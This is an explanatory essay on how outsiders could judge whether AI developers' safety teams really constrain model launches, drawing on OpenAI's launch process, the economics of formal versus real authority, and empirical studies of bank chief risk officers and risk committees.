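# Measuring whether internal safety functions at AI developers hold real authority

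## What it means for a safety team to constrain a launch

At a company that develops advanced AI models, the safety function is the people and committees who assess what harm a new model could do, or help its users do, before it is released. They also advise or decide on the release. They work in research teams, advisory groups of senior staff and board committees. The launch decision is the decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff.

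A developer may say that its safety function can stop a launch. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel at OpenAI, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt new systems that it finds unsafe. OpenAI worded the power a little differently when it announced that the panel would become an independent committee of its board, saying that the committee, "along with the full board", can delay a release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. To check whether such a statement is true, an outsider needs some knowledge of how a launch happens and a definition of power that covers more than the written rules.

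### The stages of a launch decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, is detailed enough to serve as an example. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but the company was rewriting it by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The details may therefore be out of date, but the order of the steps is probably similar at any company that tests its models before selling them.

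Before any testing, someone has to decide whether a release needs review, and the safety function has no say over a launch that never enters review. OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model meant for outside users, agents that substantially advance the state of the art even if only staff use them, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, has the final say in doubtful cases. Authority also depends on which risks a body covers, since it can have strong authority over biological weapons risks and none over a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health. OpenAI's framework deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas Kolter has described his board committee's remit as the whole range of safety and security issues.

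Staff then run evaluations, such as tests of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and report the results to the advisory group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a risk threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The safety function can delay a launch at this point if the developer postpones the launch when the group asks for more evidence.

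For a model above a threshold, staff write a further report on safeguards. It covers how severe harm could occur, the protection against each way it could occur, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or different terms of release. The safety function can therefore attach conditions at this stage. Conditions are more likely than an outright refusal, because the group has committed to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

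The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The advisory group cannot block a launch even by withholding its opinion (the framework's word is "filibuster"), because management may decide without it. If management proceeds against the group's advice, this counts as an override.

The board comes after management in the sequence. Its safety committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse those decisions. This is the only stage at which anyone other than management can block a launch, but the board must act before release to do so. After release, it has to withdraw a product that customers already use, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot withdraw them.

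Developers often release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment. If a safety function first becomes involved at a model's public launch, the company's own staff may already have been using the model for some time.

### Formal and real authority

On paper, OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a launch and its board can, but the board does not necessarily have more influence over what OpenAI releases. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more about the matter and their aims are close enough,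 the boss does better to approve what the subordinate proposes, which the paper calls rubber-stamping.

Their model has one boss and one subordinate, who between them pick one project or none. At some cost in effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well it serves her interests. Before the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect

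*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

The superior gets *B* when she has informed herself and picks her own favourite option. She gets α*B* on average when only the subordinate has informed himself and she approves his proposal. If she is informed with probability *E* and he with probability *e*, he has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive works out a new model's risks independently in one launch out of five, and the safety team does so in nine out of ten. The team then settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of launches without any right to decide. If its staff and time are cut until it reaches a view on only three launches in ten, the share falls to 24%, even though the rules have not changed.

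By the same reasoning, a formal right to decide can give its holder little real authority. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it, and that the same is true of outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the thesis. A board committee that first hears of a model when the finished safety report arrives is in a similar position. Urgency makes this worse. In a version of the model where investigation delays sales, the boss investigates less and rubber-stamps more when the product will become obsolete sooner. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who can intervene only once a project is under way. Reversing a choice at that stage causes a loss of its own, so she accepts some choices she would have overruled beforehand. A board that reviews launches after the fact can expect to do the same.

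The model fits AI launches imperfectly. Its uninformed boss would rather approve a proposal than do nothing, but a safety team often proposes doing nothing for a while, and a chief executive can see the drawbacks of waiting without understanding the risk. The product team also has its own proposal, which an executive short of time may approve without scrutiny. Much depends on the default. If launches go ahead unless someone successfully objects, the executive's haste favours the product team. If launches need the safety function's approval, the safety function has a veto and the product team has to persuade it.

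Economists disagree about how firm such a veto can be. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top and any delegation is informal. Aghion and Tirole allow for a contract that gives an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. If Baker and his colleagues are right about companies in general, an internal safety team's veto amounts to a promise by management. The promise may still hold if breaking it would lead to resignations or a scandal, but the people who made it can usually change it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but again only makes recommendations to management.

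### Would the launch have been different?

Because written rights reveal so little about real authority, it is more useful to define that authority counterfactually. A safety function had real authority over a launch if, without it, the developer would have released something different, released it at a different time, or used different safeguards. This comparison holds everything else fixed, including the law, customers, competitors and the executives' own caution. If the company's lawyers would have stopped the same launch for their own reasons, the safety team's objection did not change the outcome.

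The counterfactual definition of real authority is broader than Aghion and Tirole's. Suppose a safety team's findings alarm a chief executive, who then decides for herself to postpone a launch. In their model, she holds real authority because she was informed and chose what she preferred. Under the counterfactual definition, the safety team also had real authority, because the launch would have gone ahead on time without its findings. The broader definition suits the question of whether safety work affects launches, but it does not distinguish persuasion from power. Observers can tell the two apart only when the executive is not persuaded. Launches on which the safety team and management disagreed are therefore far more informative than launches on which they agreed, but companies also have the least reason to publicise them.

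A single launch can also mislead, because even the strongest safety team changes nothing about a harmless model that arrives with good safeguards. Real authority, in the sense that matters to outsiders, is the team's ability to constrain a launch when a model is both profitable and dangerous. Past launches are evidence about that ability, but most of them never tested it.

A hold is a launch that a developer delays, restricts, changes or cancels on safety grounds, and holds took several forms in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for a model that the company had rated "Critical" for its cybersecurity abilities. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed later in September that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*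 (AFP, 2026) reports that Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and limited who could use it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These holds are good evidence that the companies will sometimes forgo or limit a release, but weaker evidence about the authority of their safety functions. Amodei holds formal authority at Anthropic, and his announcement does not show whether he would have paused without his safety staff's advice, or whether they could have obtained a pause that he did not want.

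### Why a count of refusals misleads

How often a safety team blocks a launch is not enough to measure its power, because the count also depends on what product teams propose. A team that never blocks anything may be powerless, or it may be so respected that nobody submits an unsafe proposal. Frequent blocks may indicate a strong team, but a team that loses most of its arguments can also block often if the product teams are reckless.

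Four imaginary developers make the point. Each of them considers 40 proposed launches, and for simplicity no safety team objects to a safe one.

| Developer | Unsafe proposals | Objections by the safety team | Refusals | Unsafe launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers A and B have the same number of refusals, but management at A overrode three out of four objections, while management at B accepted all of them. Developers C and D look identical to anyone who cannot tell safe proposals from unsafe ones. Safety staff at C keep quiet because they have learned that objecting is futile, whereas product teams at D fix or drop unsafe models before the review because they know those models will not pass.

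Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules subordinates as one measure of real authority, but add that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since people do not propose what they expect to lose. In a launch decision, a strong safety function can lead product teams to hold back proposals they expect it to refuse, and a weak one can lead safety staff to hold back objections they expect to be overruled. In both cases the files contain neither refusals nor overrides.

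A committee that rarely blocks anything can still have influence. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, compares bank risk managers to the official who argued against candidates for sainthood. That official knew no more than the candidate's supporters but had different incentives. He rarely defeated a candidate, but his presence kept the proposals respectable. Berg thinks risk management works similarly. In the mortgage lending he studied, risk managers accepted more than 80% of applications, yet their involvement cut defaults by about half.

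A long run of launches without a refusal provides some statistical evidence about a safety team's authority, but only limited support for either the company or its critics. Aghion and Tirole mention other sources of evidence: questionnaires, whose interests the final decisions serve, and whose favour people in the organisation seek. The last may be the most informative for an AI developer. If product managers go to the safety team months before a launch to ask what it will accept, they evidently expect its opinion to matter. Such behaviour is an indicator, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if the safety function has real authority than if it does not.

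### Authority, competence and outcomes

A safety team may also never refuse a launch because it misses the dangers. Such a team could have real authority, with management ready to obey every objection, and never use it because its tests are poor or it is looking for the wrong risks. A powerful team can err in the other direction too, and hold back a harmless model for months. A team has authority if its judgement changes the launch, even if it lacks the competence to judge well.

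In practice, it is hard to separate a safety team's lack of authority from its lack of information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains less from investigating when the boss decides for herself more often, so he puts in less effort. Safety staff who expect management to ignore them may likewise investigate less thoroughly, which after a few years leaves the company with a team that is both weak and poorly informed. An outsider cannot tell from thin safety reports alone whether the weakness or the poor information came first.

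Outcomes are even less direct evidence of a safety team's authority. A company with a weak safety team may release ten risky models without a disaster because nobody happened to misuse them, while one with a strong and capable team may still have an accident that no test would have caught. The harms in OpenAI's framework are so rare that a company could go a few years without a catastrophe under almost any internal arrangement.

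### The comparison with banks

Banks have a similar internal conflict and a much longer record of results. The loan officers in Berg's study earned more for lending more, while the risk managers had the same information but different incentives. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, describe the same tension among executives and traders, whose pay rewards risks that improve short-run results, although the large losses arrive later, perhaps after bonuses are paid. A product team at an AI developer is in a similar position if it gains from an early launch and would see any serious harm only afterwards. Ellul and Yerramilli also examine a suspicion that outsiders have about AI safety teams. Their main rival hypothesis is that banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers", merely to satisfy supervisors. They test it by comparing tail risk, a bank's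 exposure to rare large losses, with a Risk Management Index built from facts about the risk function's standing. They note that a bank planning to take large risks has good reason to build a strong risk function, so strong functions and high risk may appear together, and the same complication applies to AI developers. But AI developers provide far fewer outcomes to study. Loans default by the thousand and bank shares trade every day, whereas AI developers have had few launches and, so far, hardly any harms on the scale that their safety rules are meant to prevent.

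## Scoring a risk officer's rank, pay and board oversight

Ellul and Yerramilli (*Journal of Finance*, 2013) tested whether the standing of risk managers affects a bank's losses, using 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks). If banks appointed risk managers only to satisfy supervisors, their standing would have no effect. The study focused on the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for managing risk across the whole firm. Because outsiders can't observe a CRO's arguments with traders, Ellul and Yerramilli scored the CRO's position and the board's oversight, mostly from public filings.

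### Six facts about each bank

Ellul and Yerramilli started with the 100 largest bank holding companies at the end of 2007. They kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, because only those companies file annual reports and proxy statements (the documents in which US companies disclose executive pay and board committees) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets. For each bank and each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers collected six facts by hand from the filings, turning to annual reports or the company itself when the filings lacked the information.

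| Component | What it records | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRO present | The bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole firm | 40% | 100% |
| CRO executive | The CRO is an executive officer | 28.9% | 64.5% |
| CRO top five | The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 11.1% | 43.5% |
| CRO centrality | The CRO's pay, excluding stock and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 0.199 | 0.305 |
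| Risk committee experience | At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31.1% | 56.5% |
| Active risk committee | The committee met more often that year than the average across all the banks | – | – |

Five of the components are yes-or-no facts and one is a ratio. A chief credit officer or chief compliance officer counts as a chief risk officer if the job covers the whole firm. The study gives no yearly figures for active committees, but the average committee met 5.4 times a year. Its published averages are slightly inconsistent, because it reports the share of experienced committees as 30.7% over the whole period but at least 31.1% in each year.

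The six facts describe the CRO's standing, not any particular decision. A bank can have a perfect score even if its CRO has never stopped a trade and has no right to do so. The results therefore have to support any inference from standing to real authority.

### Working out CRO centrality

CRO centrality is the most direct attempt to measure a CRO's power. Suppose a chief executive receives $10 million in total, and the CRO, who is among the five best-paid executives, receives $2 million in salary and cash bonus plus $1.5 million in stock. The measure excludes the CRO's stock because a risk officer whose pay rises with the share price has less reason to restrain risk-taking. CRO centrality is therefore 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20.

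US companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. When the CRO is not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli use the fifth executive's pay instead and subtract 0.01 from the ratio. If the fifth executive receives $1.8 million and the ratio is 0.18, the CRO scores 0.17. The score would be the same even if the CRO earned $600,000, which would give a ratio of 0.06.

For a bank without a CRO, they use the chief financial officer's pay where the bank discloses it, because that officer is then most likely in charge of risk. If the chief financial officer earns $2.5 million, the score is 0.25, so a bank with no CRO can score higher on this component than one with a modestly paid CRO. They argue that such rules make it harder for them to find a link between the index and risk. Their results became stronger when they gave banks without a CRO a centrality of zero.

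The ratio can also change when nothing about the CRO has. If a stock award lifts the chief executive's pay to $16 million, centrality falls from 0.20 to 0.125. Average centrality fell from 0.348 in 2003 to 0.258 in 2007, while the share of banks with a CRO rose from 91% to 97%. The averages alone do not show whether risk officers lost standing or chief executives were paid more.

### Combining the six facts into one score

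The Risk Management Index (RMI) is a weighted sum of the six components:

RMI = *w*₁ × (CRO present) + *w*₂ × (CRO executive) + … + *w*₆ × (active risk committee)

The weights were calculated from the correlations among the six facts, using a standard statistical method called principal component analysis, rather than chosen by hand. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation among banks as a single number can. Facts that tend to occur together get large weights, and a fact unrelated to the rest gets a small one. For example, if banks with a highly paid CRO usually also made the CRO an executive officer, and the number of committee meetings were unrelated to either, pay and rank would dominate the score and meetings would hardly count.

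This calculation does not use losses, so nobody can tune the weights to produce the desired result. It also means that the weights do not measure how well each fact protects a bank. If frequent committee meetings were the only thing that prevented losses, the method could still give them almost no weight. Four of the six components describe the CRO, and they overlap by construction, since a bank must have a CRO before its CRO can be among the best-paid executives. The index therefore probably gives these four more weight than the other two.

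Ellul and Yerramilli recalculated the weights every year from that year's data alone, so that no score would depend on later data. As a result, a fact can drop out of the score. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a CRO, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. A bank's score can also change because the weights changed, even if its risk function stayed the same.

Banks' average scores for 2005 and 2006 ranged from 0.144 at Corus Bankshares, which failed in 2009, to 1.272 at Wells Fargo. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.482. Wachovia scored 0.830, above the 2006 average of 0.663, but had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. The index may describe a tendency across many banks, but it is a poor guide to any single bank.

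### Lower risk after higher scores

The raw correlation between a bank's RMI and its tail risk in the following year was −0.031, too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that banks with riskier businesses tended to build stronger risk functions. Scores were higher at banks that were large, had thin capital, traded many derivatives or paid their chief executives in ways that rewarded volatility. These differences could hide any protective effect of the risk function, so the study adjusts for them when comparing banks.

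Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's average RMI in 2005 and 2006 with its results during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and lower tail risk. An RMI one standard deviation higher (a typical distance between banks) went with 10.64% lower tail risk, and with an 89% higher return on assets relative to the average for those two years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn readers to be "very cautious" with these magnitudes. The comparison cannot adjust for unobserved differences between banks, and the relationship was stronger in the crisis than in normal years.

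Ellul and Yerramilli found no reliable link between RMI and holdings of private-label mortgage-backed securities, the bundles of home loans without government backing that were central to the crisis. Banks with higher scores held fewer of these securities when the calculation assumed a straight-line relationship between holdings and bank size. But the largest banks held disproportionately many, and when the calculation allowed for this, the estimated effect of RMI shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. RMI had no significant relationship with derivatives trading either. Ellul and Yerramilli had presented lower mortgage exposure and less derivatives trading as headline findings in the July 2010 version of the study, but neither is in the abstract of the later version.

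Losing these two results matters more than losing two out of many normally would. A risk officer could have blocked the purchase of a security, whereas tail risk is a property of the share price, which many other things influence. The mortgage result would have been the study's most direct evidence that risk officers changed what a bank did. The best remaining evidence of that kind is the lower share of bad loans, which survives the adjustment for size.

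To look beyond the crisis, the study follows the banks from 1995 to 2010 and estimates

tail risk this year = *a* + *b* × RMI last year + adjustments for size, profits, capital and other traits + an adjustment for the year

In the simplest version, *b* is −0.009. The standard deviation of RMI is 0.282, so a bank with an RMI one standard deviation higher would have tail risk about 0.0025 lower (0.009 × 0.282). Average tail risk was 0.047, meaning the average share lost 4.7% on the worst 5% of trading days. The reduction is 5.4% of that, which would bring the average loss on those days to a little under 4.5%.

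Another version adds a fixed effect, a separate adjustment for each bank. This compares each bank with itself in other years, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant, such as a lasting culture of caution. Here *b* is −0.022, and a rise of one standard deviation in RMI corresponds to a 13.2% reduction in tail risk, though a rise that large must have been rare within one bank. In a related regression, the banks' identities, the year and the banks' other traits together accounted for 95% of the variation in RMI.

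The within-bank estimate is the most valuable in the study because it comes closest to measuring what happens when a given bank strengthens its risk function, but it is fragile. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”*, repeat the calculation with the index weights fixed over the whole period. The comparisons between banks hardly change, but the within-bank estimate halves to −0.011 and is no longer statistically significant. Fixed weights seem better for this purpose, because a bank's score then changes only when something at the bank changes. However, with yearly weights, the within-bank result also holds for two other measures of risk, one from option prices and one from weekly share-price swings. Adding ten investment banks and other financial firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, weakens the within-bank result but does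 not eliminate it.

The appendix also analyzes the CRO's power and the board's oversight separately. In the crisis, CRO centrality on its own had no significant relationship with tail risk, though it was associated with higher profits. Board oversight, which combines the committee's experience and activity, was associated with fewer bad loans and higher stock returns, and more weakly with lower tail risk. Over the longer period, only centrality was linked to tail risk, and that link disappeared in the within-bank comparison. A risk officer's relative pay is therefore weak evidence on its own.

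### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

A bank's management chooses both how much risk to take and how strong a chief risk officer to appoint. Whatever leads it to appoint a strong officer may also affect how much risk the bank takes, a problem economists call endogeneity. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss two ways this could distort their results.

A cautious bank may take few risks and also appoint a powerful chief risk officer (CRO) because both suit its culture (the "business model channel"). Strong CROs and low losses would then go together even if the CROs changed nothing. Banks that plan to take large risks may also build strong risk functions (the "hedging channel"), which would make those functions look less effective than they are.

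The two channels imply different reactions to a bad shock, such as the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks match their controls to their risks, those that suffered most in the crisis should have strengthened their risk functions most. Instead, banks with above-median tail risk in 1998 had lower RMI over the next eleven years, by 0.075 on average, and their scores rose no faster than other banks' scores. The paper presents this as support for the business model channel.

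Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, similarly found that banks that did badly in 1998 did badly again in the crisis a decade later. A bank's performance in 1998 was as important a predictor as its leverage (its reliance on borrowed money) just before the later crisis. Having the same chief executive both times did not explain the pattern. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) add that performance in 1998 predicted which banks would fail, and attribute the pattern to a lasting risk culture, a lasting business model or both.

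The test is imprecise because it compares the rise in RMI between 1998 and 2000 at only 37 banks. Within its margin of error, the worst-hit banks could have raised their scores by up to about 0.10 more than the others, which is as much as the average bank's entire rise in those years. Slow learning is therefore a reasonable but unproven reading of the evidence. If it is correct, it poses a problem for the study's main conclusion, because a persistent culture could produce both the high scores and the low losses.

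The fixed effects control only for culture that stays constant, so they miss changes such as a new chief executive who cuts risky lending and promotes the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used an instrumental variable, which shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. RMI rose at many banks between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian crisis and a 1999 law that let banks expand into other financial businesses. For each bank, the two researchers used the average rise among other banks of similar size to predict its own RMI from 2001 onwards, then related the predicted RMI to the bank's later risk. They used peers because a change in one bank's culture cannot have caused what other banks did earlier.

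The estimates again link higher RMI to lower tail risk, at −0.049 in the crisis and −0.021 over 2001 to 2010. Both are larger in magnitude than the corresponding ordinary estimates but much less precise, and they are significant only at the lenient 10% level. The peers' average predicts RMI well enough to pass the usual test of strength, but only narrowly over the longer period, when it scores 9.24 against a minimum of 8.96.

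The method cannot rule out the influence of factors that banks of similar size had in common. The authors sorted banks into ten size groups, so the instrument mostly compares those groups with one another. If supervisors began to watch some groups more closely around 2000, banks in those groups might have both strengthened their risk functions and taken less risk, without one causing the other. The authors adjusted for size and considered a direct effect of the instrument on risk unlikely, but no statistical test can confirm this with a single instrument.

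Past losses might also explain the whole relationship, by leading a bank to appoint a stronger CRO and to take less risk afterwards. A dynamic panel estimator addresses this by including tail risk from the previous two years. It looks at changes from year to year, which removes constant traits, and uses information from at least three years earlier as instruments. The estimate of *b* is −0.097 and highly significant, but its size is not credible. Taken literally, a one-standard-deviation rise in RMI would cut average tail risk by 58%, more than four times the largest estimate from the ordinary regressions. The check on the instruments returns a p-value of 1.000. The paper treats this as no sign of a problem, but econometricians treat a value that high as a symptom of too many instruments for the check to detect anything. The estimate makes it less likely that past losses explain the whole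 relationship, but it does not settle whether the cause is a new chief executive who changes everything at once.

The paper argues that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking, but that changing preferences also affect both the strength of the risk function and risk-taking. It finds the two explanations very hard to separate, though it holds that preferences cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence supports roughly this much. A more convincing test would need some banks to strengthen their risk functions for reasons outside their control. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* looks for such a test in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law that followed the crisis.

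### Risk managers' pay and mortgage defaults

Share prices respond to many things besides a bank's own decisions, so evidence from individual loans is useful. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) to find which arrangements kept lenders careful when they sold the loans on to investors. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to check borrowers carefully, because someone else will bear most of the losses.

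According to Ellul and Yerramilli, Keys and colleagues measure a risk manager's power as the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. This resembles CRO centrality but has a different denominator. If the five receive $20 million between them and the risk manager receives $3 million, the share is 15%. Lenders with a higher share had lower default rates on the mortgages they made. Keys and colleagues conclude that stronger risk management departments partly offset the temptation to lend carelessly.

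The outcome reflects a risk department's work more directly than a share price does, since someone at the lender approved each loan. The result fits Berg's finding that risk managers' involvement in a loan cut defaults, although Berg observed involvement directly, not a pay ratio. The endogeneity problem remains, because a lender that cares about loan quality may both pay its risk manager well and train its loan officers better. Keys and colleagues had a plausibly independent source of variation in how easily lenders could sell their loans, but not in the risk manager's pay. They also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, so outside supervision did not substitute for internal incentives in this market.

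### The six components at an AI developer

The bank studies justify looking at the standing of an AI developer's safety function, but they do not provide a formula for scoring it. There are too few AI developers to estimate weights for an index, and the evidence for any single component is weaker than the evidence for all six together. Each component is at best a possible indicator, and some apply poorly to AI developers.

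At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a chief risk officer is a named person responsible for assessing the risks of every model, whichever team built it. The person's duties matter more than their title, since a head of safety research may have no part in launch decisions. A committee such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group differs in that it spreads the responsibility over several people. Outsiders can usually find out whether such a person exists from company announcements, published safety policies and staff profiles. But all large developers may soon have one, and this measure would then no longer distinguish between them, as happened with banks by 2008.

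Outsiders can partly observe executive rank, meaning whether the head of safety belongs to the small group that runs the company, alongside the executives responsible for products and research. US securities rules define an executive officer by the person's role in making policy, and public companies have to name theirs. A private developer can give a senior title to someone with no such role. When a developer is part of a larger group, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, the parent's filings name the parent's executives, who probably don't include the developer's head of safety. Company leadership pages help, but evidence that the head of safety attends the meetings where executives decide on launches would be more useful. That evidence normally has to come from the company or its staff.

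Outsiders can almost never tell whether the head of safety at a private developer is among its five best-paid executives, because private companies do not have to publish a proxy statement. Even a leaked figure would be hard to interpret. In a bank, a high salary for a risk officer suggests that the firm values the risk function. But AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so a safety lead may be highly paid because rivals want to hire them, and still have little say over launches.

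At an AI developer, CRO centrality would be the head of safety's cash pay divided by the chief executive's total pay. Outsiders can seldom see either number, and the ratio can be misleading even when they can. A founder who is chief executive may take a token salary because their wealth is in shares. If the head of safety earned $500,000 and the chief executive $80,000, centrality would be 6.25, about twenty times the bank average. Leaving out stock made sense for banks, but it would also exclude much of what AI developers pay their senior staff.

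It is more practical to compare the pay of safety staff and product staff of the same seniority. California and New York require many employers to state pay ranges in job advertisements, so outsiders can check whether a developer values the two kinds of work equally. This comparison is of little use in assessing the risk officer's own position, and a safety team's computing budget and headcount may be better measures of its standing than salaries.

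Risk committee experience is the easiest component to observe, because directors' careers are mostly public. At an AI developer, the board's safety committee would need an independent director who has worked on the dangers it is supposed to judge, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. Experience running a technology company would not count, just as general business experience did not count at the banks. OpenAI's committee meets the expertise requirement, since its chair, Zico Kolter, studies the safety of AI models. Independence is harder to check, because a director may hold shares in the developer or in companies that depend on it.

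The last component, an active risk committee, is measured by the number of meetings it holds. Public companies in the United States report how often their board committees meet, but private developers need not, so outsiders must rely on voluntary disclosure. The number of launches is a better benchmark for developers than the one in the bank study, the average across all firms in the same year, because an average of only a few developers would mean little. A committee that meets five times a year, about as often as the average bank's, could review every launch at a developer that releases two models a year. At a developer that releases something every month, it would review most launches only afterward unless it also held special meetings. Outsiders can count launches themselves, so a developer would need to publish only the dates of its committee's meetings, not what the committee discussed.

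## Testing whether appointments and reporting lines matter

The RMI combines six facts about a bank, so readers cannot tell from a high score which of them matters. It also leaves out whom the CRO reports to. Even a high-ranking CRO may be unable to pursue a concern that the chief executive wants to drop if the CRO can reach the board only through the chief executive. Other researchers have studied the reporting line separately, and have tested whether appointing a CRO or setting up a risk committee makes a bank safer by itself.

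### Reporting lines at 85 large banks

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how US banks organised risk management in 2006 with how they performed in the crisis. They expected a chief risk officer (CRO) who reported directly to the board to have more power, because a chief executive intent on growth has reasons to play down the CRO's warnings.

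The researchers collected basic governance data on 372 banks, but smaller banks rarely disclosed a reporting line. They checked 25 more banks at random and found complete data for none of them. The reporting-line results therefore come from 85 mostly large banks. The chief risk officer (CRO) reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had no CRO or one who reported to someone else.

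The main outcome is the return on a bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank among the 85 lost 26%. The calculation is

return = *a* + *b* × (CRO reports to board) + *c* × (CRO reports to chief executive) + adjustments for other traits

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true of the bank and 0 if not, so *b* and *c* measure the gap between each small group and the other 72 banks.

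| Outcome | CRO reports to board (*b*) | CRO reports to chief executive (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Share return in the crisis | +0.241 | −0.278 |
| Share return, also adjusted for the bank's return in the 1998 crisis (75 banks) | +0.294 | −0.315 |
| Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined | +0.095 | −0.166 |

All six estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level. Based on the first pair of estimates, a bank that would otherwise have lost 26% of its share value would have lost about 2% if its chief risk officer had reported to the board, and about 54% if that officer had reported to the chief executive.

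These effects are very large, and they depend on a group of only seven banks. If one of the seven did 70 percentage points better than its other traits would predict, that bank alone would raise the group's average by 10 points. The calculation also adjusts for 14 other traits, which is a lot for a sample of 85 banks.

A lack of authority does not easily explain the poor results of the six banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, because all six CROs sat on the executive board. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had no CRO, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. Risk managers at the 72 comparison banks therefore probably had less standing, on average, than the six CROs, yet their banks did better. Some other feature of the six banks, such as their lines of business, may account for the difference.

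Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. They acknowledge that an unobserved trait could still explain both the reporting lines and the better results, and that they had no valid instrument to rule this out. The reporting line may be a sign of an attentive board rather than a cause of better results. This matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to impose a reporting line, but less to an outsider judging a company, because a reporting line with no effect of its own can still be evidence of an attentive board. It stops being useful evidence once companies adopt it because others expect it.

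Most of the other risk-governance measures had no significant relationship with crisis returns. Across all 372 banks, the estimates for having a CRO on the executive board (−0.024) and for having a risk committee (−0.093) were not significantly different from zero. The independence of the committee's members made no significant difference either. Banks with more former bankers and insurers on the full board did worse, significantly so in two of the five versions of the calculation. These results fit poorly with the RMI, which is higher for banks that have a CRO of executive rank and financial experience on the risk committee.

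The frequency of committee meetings is an exception. Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with a return 31 percentage points lower, and each meeting a year with a return 4.8 points higher. Taken literally, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year (0.307 ÷ 0.048 = 6.4), and the average committee met about four times. Only around 20 of the banks had a committee, so the break-even point is very uncertain, but the pattern suggests that how active a committee is is more informative than whether it exists.

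### Banks that the law forced to act

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. One loss can't show what such committees and officers achieve on average. A law that requires only some banks to have them offers a better test.

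The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee that had an independent chair and met at least four times a year. Rules under the Act also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and used two methods to estimate the effect on bank risk.

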